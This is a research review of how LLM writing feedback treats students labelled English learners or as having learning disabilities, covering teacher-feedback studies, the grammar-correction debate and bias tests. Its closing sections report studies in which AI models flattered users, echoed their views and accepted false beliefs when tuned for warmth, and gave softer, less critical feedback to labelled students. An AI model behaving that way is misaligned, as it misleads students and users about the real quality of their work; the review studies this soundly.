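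These are impressive results for one sentence, but the first experiment included only 44 students, half of them Black. Only about eleven Black students received each note, so the percentages would have changed a lot if a few of them had decided differently. The effects were strongest among Black students who mistrusted their school, which suggests that the note works by removing a doubt about the teacher's motives. It is plausible that English learners and students with learning disabilities have the same doubt and wonder whether a criticism is really about their label, but these experiments did not test that.

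The note also may not work if it comes from software. A seventh-grader can believe a teacher who has known them for months and writes "I know that you can reach them," but an LLM that has read one essay has no basis for saying so. Students would also soon stop noticing a sentence that appeared under every piece of work. The note depends on the criticism it accompanies as well, and a declaration of high standards would seem insincere if attached to three spelling corrections.

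### Hedged comments in a second language

Researchers who study teachers' comments distinguish three ways of asking for a change. "Add evidence" is direct. "Do you have any evidence for this?" is indirect, because the student has to work out that the question is a request. "Perhaps you could add a little evidence" is hedged, because "perhaps" and "a little" soften the request. Fluent speakers usually recognise all three as requests, but someone who learned English from a textbook may answer "yes" to the question without adding any evidence.

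In 2001, Fiona Hyland and Ken Hyland documented such misunderstandings in a close study of two teachers' written feedback to university students learning English. Praise was the most common type of comment, but the teachers often used it to soften criticism, and they also hedged many of their criticisms. Some students did not understand what the teacher wanted.

Hansen (2008), in *The Effects of Second Language Status on the Comprehension and Perception*, measured how well native and non-native English speakers at university understood teacher comments on essays. The students decided whether each comment called for a correction and, if so, made it. Both groups recognised direct comments faster than indirect or hedged ones. For positive comments, they responded most slowly and least accurately to indirect wording. But both groups took longest to make corrections when the comment was direct,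 so students may not act faster on wording they understand faster.

Hansen also asked participants what they thought of the papers. Non-native speakers were more likely to give an A to papers with hedged comments and a C to papers with indirect ones. A student who reads "perhaps you could add a little evidence" may therefore understand the request but conclude that the essay is nearly finished. A simple comprehension test would not detect that mistake.

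According to Saidi and Khosravi's *Directness Types and the Possible Effect on EFL Learners' Perception* (2013), a 2010 article by Baker and Bricker also found that less direct comments are harder and slower to understand. The article may use the same data as Hansen's thesis, so the two may not be independent evidence.

Saidi and Khosravi's own experiment found no significant effect of wording. They gave 120 Iranian university students an essay with six comments, in a direct, indirect or hedged version. Students had to decide whether each comment was positive or negative and whether it required a correction. On the first question, they averaged 4.42 correct answers out of six with direct comments, 3.85 with indirect ones and 4.00 with hedged ones. With only 40 students per version, the experiment was probably too small to detect a real difference of this size. The low scores are more worrying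 than the lack of a significant difference, since guessing would give three out of six and these students were studying English translation or literature. Some comments, such as the hedged "Imagery is used nearly great," may also have confused students because they were ungrammatical.

*'Would you perhaps consider …'* (Nurmukhamedov and Kim, 2010) compared statements, commands, questions and hedged comments on essays by students learning English as a second language. Hedged comments were associated with substantial and effective revisions, although interviews showed that some students had trouble working out their purpose. The association does not prove that hedging caused the better revisions, because teachers may hedge when they suggest a major change to an argument and use a command for a missing comma. The major change would look more substantial however it was worded.

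A direct comment may be clearer to an English learner, though a hedged one leaves more of the decision to the writer. The model used "consider" less often when the student was labeled an English learner, and this would be harmless, perhaps even helpful, wherever it wrote "add evidence" instead.

A comment can be direct about the problem but leave the solution open, as in this invented example:

> You have not shown that students are short of time. Add evidence. You could count homework hours or describe one student's afternoon. Choose the one that fits your essay best.

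The student cannot mistake this for optional advice but still has a decision to make. English learners born in the United States may have heard "you might want to" all their lives and may not need special wording.

### Soft feedback without a label

LLMs also give soft feedback when given no information about the student. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared instructors' comments with those of three models on 3,041 short answers by computer science students at a Spanish university. The models received only the question, the student's answer and the instructor's ideal answer.

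The difference was clearest for the weakest answers, which instructors had graded 0 to 2 out of 10. The models included praise in 47 to 57 percent of their comments on these answers, compared with 22.6 percent of instructors' comments. Instructors pointed out a misconception in 31.5 percent of their comments, compared with 5 to 7 percent for the models. On a tone scale from −1 to +1, instructors averaged −0.07 and the models averaged between +0.17 and +0.26.

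The models praised 78 to 87 percent of answers overall and praised weak answers less often. Their failure to identify misconceptions is more serious. Instructors mentioned misconceptions about twice as often for the weakest answers as for all answers, but the models mentioned them no more often and tended to list missing content instead. A student who thinks a software container is a kind of virtual machine might be told to write more about containers, and then repeat the mistake.

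The instructors were more likely than the models to let failing students know that something was wrong, but they rarely suggested how to improve. Only 3.3 percent of their comments on the weakest answers included a suggestion, compared with 60 to 77 percent of the models' comments, though Zhao and colleagues describe the models' suggestions as generic.

The percentages are approximate because the researchers classified comments by searching for typical words and checked only a sample by hand. They treated "incorrect" as a sign of a misconception and "correctly" as a sign of praise, so "You did not explain this correctly" could count as praise. Their definition of praise also included acknowledging anything the student got right, which may well be appropriate for an answer worth two points. The models' comments averaged 23 to 28 words and the instructors' averaged 59, so the models' comments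 had less room to explain a mistake. Two of the three models, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were small and cheap, and stronger models may diagnose mistakes better.

Similar evidence comes from maths tutoring. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared replies by human tutors and seven older LLMs to the same students' mistakes. The models were more polite than expert tutors, and generally did less to get students to check their answers or explain their reasoning. Among replies to the same mistake, politer ones tended to get lower ratings for teaching quality. But the best models were rated nearly as highly overall as the expert tutors, so a polite reply can still be good teaching.

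Comparing a model's feedback with and without a label shows only how much softer the label makes the feedback. To detect whether the model is soft on all students, researchers need to compare its feedback with good teachers' comments on the same work.

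## Should feedback for English learners concentrate on grammar?

English learners need some feedback on grammar, but there is little reason to concentrate on it. Correction can make a student's later writing more accurate, and accuracy affects grades. But LLMs correct a lot even when the prompt contains no information about the student, so English learners who use them will probably get enough corrections and may well get too few comments on their arguments.

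### What models do without a label

Mah, Tan and colleagues, in *From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue*, compared LLM feedback on student writing with feedback from 12 expert teachers. They sorted the differences into cognitive, social and structural ones, or roughly what the feedback is about, how it treats the writer and how it is organised. The models mainly corrected sentences and treated students as novices who needed remedial help, while the teachers commented at several levels of the text and treated students as writers with decisions to make. Mah and colleagues call the teachers' approach dialogic, meaning it works like one side of a conversation.

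*Developing Language Models for Power-Affirming Writing Feedback* (Tan, Mah and colleagues, 2024), a poster from much the same team, gives examples of such comments. One praises a student's inference about a character whose family Christmas embarrasses her, then asks what else could explain the embarrassment and what it reveals about her attitude to her own culture. Another responds to a lower-case "i" with "'I' is your pronoun you are important make sure you capitalize". This gives the student a reason to want to make the correction, whereas GPT-4o, correcting the same mistake for a supposed English learner, cited a rule of English grammar.

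Twelve expert teachers are a high standard for comparison. According to the poster, this kind of feedback is uncommon even among experts, so an average teacher's comments might be more like the models'.

Models can also discuss arguments when asked. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FOXGLOVE*, gave 14 writing instructors and four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same instructions for commenting on 69 essays by twelfth-graders. Each comment on a passage had to address the writer's position, claims, evidence, counterclaims or rebuttals. About 40 percent of comments in both groups concerned claims, and the shares for the other categories were also similar. The instructions left little room for grammar, so the experiment can't show how often the models would have corrected it without such instructions. The Hechinger Report describes an earlier comparison in which ChatGPT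 did slightly better than trained evaluators at commenting on reasoning and evidence. The tendency to correct sentences therefore seems to depend on the request and probably doesn't reflect an inability to discuss ideas.

The focus of automated feedback also depends on the model. When Almousa and colleagues asked models for one comment on each paragraph of university students' essays, more than 60 percent of the comments from a small Llama model pointed out mistakes. Three other models, including Gemini 2 Flash, used more than half of their comments to ask for more detail or development. The mistakes category included faulty organisation and logic as well as grammar, so the share of Llama's comments that concerned grammar was lower than the total for mistakes.

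Even when a model discusses an English learner's argument, the student may not be able to follow the English. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the models' comments averaged 87 words and a grade 14.4 reading level, while the instructors' comments averaged 38 words and grade 8.5. The models' comments also contained about a quarter as many questions per hundred words as the instructors' did.

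The label "English learner" adds to the correction a student receives. But in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, words typical of feedback with that label appeared more than half as often in feedback with no label. This suggests that the default accounts for at least as much of the correction an English learner receives as the label does, though it is only a rough measure of attention to grammar because not all of those words concern grammar.

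### The dispute over correcting grammar

Teachers of second-language writing concentrated on errors long before LLMs existed. In 1985, Vivian Zamel examined teachers' comments on essays by university students learning English. The teachers responded more readily to language mistakes than to what the students were trying to say. Many of their comments were vague or contradictory, and the teachers seldom expected students to make more than surface-level changes. Zamel thought they saw themselves as language teachers rather than writing teachers.

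In 1996, John Truscott argued that teachers of second-language writing should stop correcting grammar altogether, because experiments had shown no lasting benefit. He found this unsurprising because learners acquire grammar gradually and partly in a fixed order, so a note about the "-s" in "she walks" does little for someone who isn't ready for it. He also thought correction did harm by taking up time, discouraging students and teaching them to write short, safe sentences.

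Truscott was asking whether students' *new* writing improved. A student who copies a correction into the next draft improves that draft but may make the same mistake next week. He relied partly on a 1984 experiment by Harriet Semke with university students learning German. Students who received comments only on content wrote more and made better general progress than students whose errors the teacher corrected, and their writing was no less accurate.

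Dana Ferris replied in 1999 that Truscott had given up on correction too early. She argued that the experiments differed too much in their students and methods to support his sweeping conclusion, and that the failure of careless correction was little evidence against correction that was selective and clear. She distinguished "treatable" errors, which break a rule the student can learn, such as a past tense without "-ed", from errors such as an odd choice of word, for which there may be no rule to teach. Ferris also pointed out that students wanted correction, though she accepted that the evidence for it was thin.

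Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, disagreed at first. In his 2007 meta-analysis, Truscott estimated that correction slightly harmed accuracy and that any benefit must be very small. In 2015, EunYoung Kang and Zhaohong Han combined 21 studies and found a gain in accuracy of a little over half a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile of an uncorrected group. Newer experiments probably explain much of the change. In many of them, researchers corrected only one or two kinds of error, such as the choice between "a" and "the", and compared the students with an uncorrected group.

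These experiments therefore support Ferris over Truscott on whether correction can improve accuracy. But they measured accuracy, and an essay can become more accurate without becoming more convincing. They also don't resolve Truscott's objection that correction takes time a teacher could spend on the student's ideas.

### Why students need some correction

Surveys of second-language students have found for decades that many ask for correction. Truscott correctly replied that wanting correction doesn't make it effective. But a student who expects corrections and gets none may conclude that the writing has no errors, or that the teacher hasn't bothered to look for them.

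Accuracy also affects grades. In the essay task of Smarter Balanced, a test used by several US states, students can earn four points for organisation, four for evidence and elaboration, and two for conventions such as grammar and spelling. Conventions are worth a fifth of the points, so they deserve attention but not most of the feedback. English learners have another reason to care about accuracy, because each year they take an English proficiency test that includes writing, and the results largely determine when they stop being classified as English learners.

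Learning English is a legitimate goal in itself, and US schools have a legal duty to help English learners do it. A tool that ignored errors in a student's verb endings to avoid seeming prejudiced would withhold useful criticism. Attention to grammar becomes deficit framing only when the tool assumes errors because a student is labeled an English learner, or when grammar corrections replace the rest of the feedback.

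### What corrections can crowd out

Students have limited time and attention for revision, and they tend to use it on the easiest comments. Helm and Hesse (2026), in *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake*, cite a study by Yu and Xie in which high-school students acted on 86 percent of AI comments about surface features such as grammar, but only 32 percent of those about meaning. They also cite a study of a German feedback platform in which 48 percent of 14,236 school students changed nothing.

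The comments about meaning may have been worse, but they also take more work to act on. A missing "-s" takes two seconds to fix and a missing reason may take ten minutes, so a student who gets both comments will probably fix the "-s" first and may stop there. The low rate of use is a better argument for making comments on meaning fewer and clearer than for giving students only the comments they'll use, because students can't act on comments they never receive.

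In *AI Gives Corrective Feedback. My Students Still Didn't Improve*, language teacher Frank Carrizo Zirit describes letting his students ask a chatbot for corrections before they submitted a final draft. The sentences came back cleaner and the vocabulary more sophisticated, but the arguments were still weak. This is one teacher's anecdote, with no comparison group, but it shows how polished language can hide a weak argument.

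Teachers can avoid some of the conflict by correcting mistakes later. The composition instructor in the study by Almousa and colleagues pointed out mistakes in 11 percent of comments on first drafts and 24 percent on revised drafts. Requests to develop an idea fell from 24 percent to under 8 percent. This order makes sense because students waste effort when they correct every verb in a paragraph they later delete.

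Four of the six models did the opposite. The share of Gemini's comments that were about mistakes fell from 27 percent on first drafts to 12 percent on revised ones, while its requests for development became more common. Almousa and colleagues counted a significant change in either direction as adaptation, so their totals include these models. Other good teachers may work differently, but a school that wants feedback on ideas first and corrections later can't assume that telling a model which draft it is reading will produce that order.

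### What AI feedback does for second-language writers

In *AI Feedback to L2 Writers*, Hyland (2026) reviews what AI feedback does well and badly for people writing in a second language (L2). Its strengths include grammar, word choice, clarity and basic structure, such as noticing a missing conclusion. It is weaker on argument, audience and the conventions of particular subjects, and it can be generic, as in "consider improving your argument". Hyland calls AI "selectively reliable" and recommends using it for routine corrections so that teachers have more time for ideas.

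This division of labour is sensible if the teacher gives the feedback that the tool doesn't. If a busy teacher relies on the tool's comments alone, the student gets only routine corrections. Part of Hyland's case also rests on indirect evidence. He notes that essays written by AI use fewer hedges, questions and first-person statements than students' essays, and infers that AI may struggle to advise students on developing a voice. But a model that writes impersonal essays could still detect that a student's essay never addresses its reader.

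In *Comparing AI and human feedback at higher education*, Cengiz and Yigitoglu Aptoula (2025) compared comments by ChatGPT-4o and three teachers on 117 texts by Turkish university students learning English. ChatGPT's prompt listed the areas to cover and gave sample feedback. About 88 percent of its comments were correct and suited to the student's level, and 6 percent were wrong, including some corrections to English that was already correct. The rest were unnecessary. ChatGPT also found 858 genuine problems that the teachers hadn't mentioned.

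ChatGPT matched 65 percent of the Turkish teachers' comments on grammar, but only about 23 percent of those on content or organisation. This fits Hyland's description, but the low figure is hard to interpret because two competent readers will both notice an error such as "he go" but may question different parts of an argument. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, two instructors' comments on the same essay concerned overlapping sentences only 17 percent of the time, about the same as for an instructor and a model (18 percent). A second teacher might not have matched many more of the Turkish teachers' comments on content than ChatGPT did.

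Students with weaker English can apparently benefit from feedback on their arguments. *AI vs. teacher feedback on EFL argumentative writing* (2025) describes an experiment in Jordan with university students learning English as a foreign language (EFL). The students wrote about whether university should be free, then revised their work after feedback from either their teacher or GPT-4. GPT-4 was prompted to focus on things such as clarity and counterarguments, and not to rewrite anything. Scores rose by similar amounts with both kinds of feedback, and rose most among students with weaker English.

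The experiment has several weaknesses. Every student received feedback, so some of the gain may come simply from writing a second draft. The researchers assigned whole classes instead of individuals, and the paper gives the number of students as 60 in one place and 120 in another. Still, the experiment offers no support for the idea that students must fix their grammar before they can work on an argument.

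### A study of 20,000 drafts

*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of grammar feedback for language learners, tested only that kind of feedback. It used 20,255 drafts from 1,899 second-year university students in a compulsory online English course that assigned seven short essays and allowed up to three drafts of each. After submitting a draft, students could open a screen that highlighted errors and explained "What's wrong" and "What to do", but they had to make the changes themselves.

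Three systems produced the comments, all using GPT-4o to correct the draft first. One system then filled in templates, much as older software did, while the other two used GPT-4o to write an explanation. Students received comments from different systems on different essays, which makes the comparison fairer than giving each class its own system.

Half the students never opened the feedback. The systems generated 144,790 comments, and students viewed 19,470 of them, or 13 percent. Among students who opened the feedback, those in the lowest proficiency group viewed the fewest comments per draft. The availability of automated feedback, one of its main selling points, did little here for the students who probably had the most to correct.

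Coyne and colleagues asked four experienced teachers to rate a sample of 581 comments. The teachers gave the two LLM systems an average of about 4.4 out of 5 and the templates 3.1, mainly because few of the template comments explained why something was wrong. Students, who could click "like" or "dislike", showed little preference between the systems. Likes made up 90 percent of their reactions to the template comments, compared with 93 and 95 percent for the LLM systems. Teacher ratings averaged 4.12 for comments that students liked and 3.83 for those they disliked, a difference that was not statistically significant.

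Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers' ratings and students' reactions measure different things. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. Students left about 600 reactions, only 45 of them dislikes, so a real link between ratings and reactions would have been hard to detect. Students who click "like" may also be unusually keen. The teachers didn't agree much with one another, and their agreement on whether a comment was comprehensible to the learner was close to chance. Almost all of them said yes almost every time, and agreement measured against chance can be low in such cases even when raters usually give the same answer. The result is still a reason not to rely on teachers alone to judge what learners can understand.

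Nearly all the LLM comments also gave the correct answer. An earlier paper by the same team, *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), favors hints that lead learners to correct themselves, because the aim is to develop their skill over several attempts. The larger study didn't test whether students learned anything, so it can't show how much learning, if any, they lost by being given the answers. It also can't show whether students would have opened the screen more often if it had included feedback on their ideas.

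### University students abroad and schoolchildren in the United States

The students in Turkey and Jordan, and those in the study by Coyne and colleagues, were undergraduates who shared a first language with their classmates. Most US eighth-graders classified as English learners, by contrast, were born in the United States, and many have picked up English by ear. They may usually make subjects and verbs agree without knowing what "subject-verb agreement" means, whereas a Turkish undergraduate may know the term and still make agreement errors.

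A more important difference is what each student still has to learn. The undergraduate has probably learned to build an argument in Turkish and now needs the English for it, while the eighth-grader is learning to argue and learning English at the same time, often in the same lesson. If feedback covers only the English, the undergraduate can still draw on what they know about argument, but the eighth-grader may get no instruction in it at all.

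Perhaps the closest evidence on correction comes from a 2012 experiment by Catherine van Beuningen, Nivja de Jong and Folkert Kuiken with 268 students at multilingual secondary schools in the Netherlands, who wrote in Dutch. Some students had all their errors corrected or marked, while others checked their own work or wrote another text. Students who received the feedback wrote more accurately in new texts weeks later, and Truscott's fear that they would resort to simpler sentences wasn't borne out. This supports correcting every error, at least if accuracy is the only goal, but the researchers didn't measure the quality of the students' ideas.

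### One paragraph, two feedback plans

Suppose an eighth-grade English learner writes this invented paragraph:

> Community service should be required because it help students know their neighbors. Last year my brother volunteer at the food bank and he meet many old people from our street. Before that he never talk to them. One man teach him how to fix a bike. If school don't require it, students will stay in house and play game.

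A tool that corrected all eight errors would change "help" to "helps", "volunteer" to "volunteered", "meet" to "met", "talk" to "talked", "teach" to "taught", "don't" to "doesn't", "in house" to "at home" and "game" to "games". Each correction is right, and the student could copy them all in two minutes. Four of them concern the same problem, the past tense, but a list of separate corrections doesn't make that obvious.

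The revised paragraph would also have the same gap in its argument. The brother chose to help at a food bank, and his story shows that this can introduce people to their neighbours. But the student is arguing that schools should make everyone do it, and someone who has to be there might talk to nobody.

The other plan has one comment on the argument and one on the error that keeps recurring:

> Your brother's story shows how helping at a food bank can turn strangers into friends. But he chose to go. Some people will say that students who are forced to go won't talk to anyone. Add two or three sentences to answer them.

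> "Last year" shows that this story is in the past. Change "volunteer" to "volunteered". Three more verbs in the story need to change. Find and fix them. Two of them do not end in "-ed" in the past tense.

The comment on the argument starts from what the student has written and raises an objection that a fluent writer would also have to answer. It ends with a plain instruction because some learners miss a request phrased as a hint or a question. The comment on the past tense gives one answer and leaves the student to find the other three. Tense errors like these are treatable in Ferris's sense, although "met" and "taught" are irregular and the student may need to look them up.

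This plan leaves four errors uncorrected, and a teacher might reasonably object that the student will think "school don't" is fine. The tool could show a note that it has marked only one kind of error, and cover "help" and "don't" on the next draft, because both involve matching a verb to its subject. If the essay is going on a classroom wall or to a real principal, the student deserves a full correction before it goes. Feedback would also have to start with the language if the errors made the story impossible to follow, but a reader can understand every sentence here.

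No published trial seems to have compared these two plans with English learners in US schools. The experiments on correcting one or two kinds of error support the comment on the past tense, but the Dutch results suggest that the full list might also improve accuracy. The case for the shorter plan therefore depends mostly on the argument that it gives the student something to think about and few enough corrections to leave time to do so.

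A tool can follow this plan without the label "English learner" because the recurring error is visible in the paragraph. But a carefully worded prompt may not be enough. *When Less is More*, a post from CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University, describes an attempt to make GPT-4o correct only clear errors in 1,000 short essays by Korean writers. However the researchers worded the instructions, the model kept rewriting sentences to sound more like a native speaker's, which can hide the original mistake among other changes. Further training on about 500 examples of minimal correction worked much better.

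## Why do models treat labelled students differently?

Models most likely treat a label in the prompt as something to act on, and associations they learned from human writing shape how they respond. Training that rewards models for pleasing people may add some of the warmth in comments to students with learning disabilities, but it doesn't explain the feedback to English learners well. These explanations are uncertain because most of the evidence is about teachers or other tasks, not LLM comments on essays.

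Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, which produces a base model. They then tune it on examples of good answers, and usually also on judgements about which of two answers people prefer. Training on these judgements is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Finally, someone writes a prompt. The different treatment could come from the text, the preferences or the prompt, and we would expect different results depending on which is the source.

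| | It comes from human writing | It comes from preference training | It comes from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model, before tuning | Already shows the pattern | Shows little of it | Shows little of it, because base models follow instructions poorly |
| An irrelevant fact, such as "takes the bus to school" | Changes nothing | Changes little | Changes something |
| An instruction to disregard the label | Removes little | Removes little | Removes most of the pattern |
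| The kind of change | Matches common beliefs about the group | Warmer, with less criticism | Matches whatever need the label suggests |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Tan and colleagues favour human writing as the cause and say that LLMs reproduce teachers' biases, but they did not test this.

### Teachers and the English learner label

If models learned the pattern from people, people should show it too. This is hard to check because children classified as English learners have weaker English on average, so a teacher who rates them lower may be rating them accurately.

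*English Learner Labeling* (Umansky and Dumont, 2021) could avoid this problem because US states and districts used different English tests and pass marks, so two children with the same English could be classified differently depending on where they lived. A federal survey of children who entered kindergarten in 2010 had given them all the same English tests. Umansky and Dumont started with 2,155 multilingual children in public schools and matched those with similar English, family income, ethnicity and other characteristics. This left 1,262 children, including 724 in programmes for English learners. After matching, children in these programmes also had almost the same reading and maths scores as those who were not.

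Teachers rated each child's skills in four subjects and were told to credit anything the child could do only in the home language. In kindergarten, they rated the English learners 0.10 standard deviations lower, which could be chance. The gap was 0.26 in first grade, enough to move a child from the middle of the ratings to about the 40th percentile, and 0.14 in second grade, a borderline result. The first-grade effect is more than half the raw difference in ratings between multilingual children with and without the label.

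Prejudice doesn't explain all of this gap. Children in English learner programmes may get less teaching in other subjects and fall behind, which would make a lower rating accurate. When Umansky and Dumont accounted for children's test scores at the end of kindergarten, the first-grade gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.14 and became only borderline significant. The label alone also doesn't easily explain the timing. Ratings differed least in kindergarten, when teachers already knew the classification and the children's skills were most alike. In a further check that used each child's current classification instead of the one from kindergarten, the differences were smaller and none was statistically significant. The label probably lowers teachers' ratings, but by less than the headline figure.

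The effect also seemed weaker in bilingual classrooms. In first grade, English learners who had been in ordinary kindergarten classes got ratings 0.30 standard deviations below those of similar children without the label. For those from bilingual classes, the gap was 0.12, which could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two gaps. Bilingual classes also attract different teachers and families, which could explain the difference. If the difference is real, a plausible reason is that Spanish-speaking teachers can hear how well a child reasons in Spanish. A model given an essay and the words "English language learner" doesn't have that evidence.

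A low rating does not show that a teacher sets easier tasks. A 2019 study by Murphy and Torff, which Umansky and Dumont cite, is closer to feedback. It found that teachers thought demanding instruction that involves critical thinking was less suitable for English learners than for other students. A model that had learned this association might well write fewer comments about evidence and reasoning for students labelled as English learners.

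### Teachers and the learning disability label

Large surveys provide similar but weaker evidence for learning disabilities. In *Stigma of a Label*, which used data on about 11,740 US adolescents, Shifrer (2013) found that teachers and parents expected students labelled with learning disabilities to get less education than unlabelled students with similar achievement and behaviour. The labelled students also expected less of themselves, partly because their teachers and parents did. In her dissertation, *The structural and social correlates of the learning disability label*, she found that the gap was larger among students who were higher achieving or came from more advantaged families, so the label seemed to matter most when other evidence about the student was most favourable.

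Shifrer's study had no accidental difference in pass marks to rely on, and two students with the same grades may differ in ways a survey misses. One may need three hours for homework that takes the other an hour, and a teacher who knows this has a reason to expect less of that student. Shifrer herself told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that unmeasured factors might explain the result (Dolan, 2014, *Students labeled with a learning disability face lowered expectations*).

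Experiments with invented students avoid this problem. In *Teacher Response to Learning Disability*, Clark (1997) gave 97 elementary teachers in California eight short descriptions of boys who had just failed a test. The descriptions varied in whether the boy had high or low ability, whether he worked hard, and whether he got help from the school's "Resource Specialist", which California teachers would recognise as a sign of a learning disability. The teachers gave each boy anything from five gold stars to five red ones, then rated their anger, their pity and the chance that he would fail again.

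The clearest contrast in stars was between two able boys who made little effort. The boy without a disability got the harshest response of all eight boys, while the boy with one got a small reward for the same failure. In three of the four pairs, teachers felt less anger and more pity towards the boy with the disability, and in three they thought he was more likely to fail again. The difference in expected failure was clearest for the two able, hard-working boys, which fits the pattern in Shifrer's dissertation. But of the two hard-working boys with low ability, the one without a disability got slightly more reward, and teachers pitied both equally.

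Clark's results resemble the kinder, less critical feedback that Tan and colleagues collected under the learning disability label. But Clark's teachers were responding to hypothetical boys, and they awarded stars rather than writing comments. Help from a specialist is also evidence of past difficulty, so it was reasonable for the teachers to give it some weight when predicting the next test.

A recent experiment from Germany separates what teachers predict from what they do. Kashikar, Lüke and Grosche (2025), in *Effects of Diagnostic Labels for Students With Learning Problems on Teachers' Stereotypes*, had 413 teachers read about a ten-year-old with problems in reading, writing and maths. Some versions added a diagnosis. Among teachers who saw no diagnosis, 27 percent recommended a special school for the child's secondary education. Among those who saw "learning disability" and remembered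 it afterwards, 49 percent did. (Dropping the forgetful makes the groups a little less comparable than random assignment would.)

Yet the label did not change how competent the teachers thought the child was. The maths exercises they chose for the child added up to 7.0 points of difficulty out of a possible 30 with the learning disability label and 6.7 without a diagnosis. The description already made the child's difficulties plain, so the label gave them less new information, and the German category is broader than the American one. Still, these teachers lowered their forecast for a labelled child without setting easier work, whereas the models' comments on essays seem to have changed the task itself. This is a reason to doubt that the models simply copied teachers.

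Teachers also do not all respond to the label in the same way. Woodcock and Jiang (2013), in *Teachers' causal attributional responses of students with learning disabilities in China*, asked 103 teachers how they explained students' results and found that their explanations differed little between students with and without learning disabilities.

### Two biases that concern race

The research on softened criticism is about race, so applying it to English learners or students with learning disabilities is an inference. In *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias* (Harber, Gorman and colleagues, 2012), White teachers commented on a poorly written essay that they believed was by a Black, Latino or White student. The 113 teachers came from two districts in the New York area, according to Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*.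 They gave more positive feedback when they thought the writer was Latino. When they thought the writer was Black, they did so only if they lacked support from colleagues and administrators.

Croft and Schmader (2012), in *The feedback withholding bias*, examined withheld criticism rather than extra praise. According to Pacific Standard's *Are Evaluators Afraid To Criticize Minority Students?*, White undergraduates at the University of British Columbia gave fewer negative comments and higher grades to essays supposedly written by minority high school students than to essays of similar quality supposedly written by White ones. Croft and Schmader traced the missing criticism to evaluators who worried about appearing racist.

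That motive does not easily apply to dyslexic students, because a teacher who criticises their essays may fear seeming unkind but is unlikely to fear seeming racist. Nishen and Kessels (2022) describe a more general process, in which teachers soften their private judgements when they communicate them because students need encouragement. This could apply to any student a teacher considers fragile, but it would not explain the corrections under the English learner label, which were not soft.

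The feedback that Tan and colleagues generated for a student described as Hispanic can be roughly compared with the Latino result. The words "error", "proofread" and "avoid" appeared less often than in feedback for a White student, which looks like teachers' leniency. But the feedback also mentioned language more often, much as it did under the English learner label. The models therefore resemble teachers only partly, even for the groups that the research on teachers covers.

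### From human writing to a model's comments

Not many teachers publish their comments on students' essays, so an LLM's training data probably contains far more lesson plans, advice pages and textbooks about teaching. Many of these sensibly tell teachers to break tasks into steps for students with dyslexia, or to teach English learners vocabulary and verb tenses. A model trained on such pages would connect "learning disability" with "break down" and "English learner" with "verb". So some of the pattern may come from the model applying good advice to essays that don't call for it, rather than from teachers' prejudice.

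It is fairly certain that models can learn associations of this kind from ordinary text. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research on simpler systems, which represent a word by the words that appear near it. After training on standard collections of text, these systems reproduced associations that psychologists find in people. They had no preference training, so it cannot have caused the associations.

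Such associations also survive tuning. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with GPT-4, which did well on standard bias tests. Asked questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, for instance, it correctly said so 98 percent of the time instead of relying on a stereotype. They then gave eight models a less obvious test, modelled on one that psychologists use with people. The model received two group names and a list of words, and had to write one of the names next to each word. The score is

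bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

Suppose a model pairs "disabled" with eight words, six of them unpleasant, and "able-bodied" with eight words, six of them pleasant. The score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. The models showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They associated English learners with negative words, though less strongly than "black" or "dark". The association for disability was among the stronger ones in the health category. In a second test, which had models assign people to roles or tasks, they also tended to decide against disabled people.

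The word test is quite artificial, since the model has to link every word to one group or the other. Linking English learners with unpleasant words is also different from believing that they can't argue. But the results show that a model can give faultless answers about fairness and still treat groups differently when the question is less direct. A vendor that asked its model whether English learners can write good arguments would learn very little about the feedback the model gives them.

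*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same inconsistency in later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models that reason before answering may do somewhat better, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that reasoning reduces some of the associations. Reasoning could make essay feedback better or worse, because a model that reasons at length about a student's "needs" might also give the label more weight.

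Bai and colleagues did not include a base model, so they could not see whether tuning had added or removed bias. The closest comparison is Alpaca-7B, which they list with the preference-trained models, although its developers at Stanford tuned it only on example answers. Alpaca was less biased than most of the other models, but so was Llama 2 Chat 7B, which is the same size and did have preference training. Larger models tended to be more biased, so size explains Alpaca's lower bias at least as well as its lack of preference training does.

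Human writing cannot be the only cause, because GPT-OSS-20B wrote slightly harder explanations for disabled students even though it was presumably trained on much the same kind of text as other models.

### Does training to please make feedback softer?

There is good evidence that preference training encourages models to be agreeable. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, asked AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and maths solutions. Comments on the same text were more positive when users said they liked it and more negative when they said they disliked it. The researchers also found that, in a large set of human preference judgements, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would prefer. However, some of this tendency to agree was already present before preference training began.

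Warmth can also make a model less likely to correct users. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher at the Oxford Internet Institute trained five models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer versions had factual error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to accept a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. If the words "learning disability" prompt a sympathetic response as sadness does, a model could similarly write "Great start!" and leave out the criticism that should follow. This is conjecture, because the experiment did not include labelled students.

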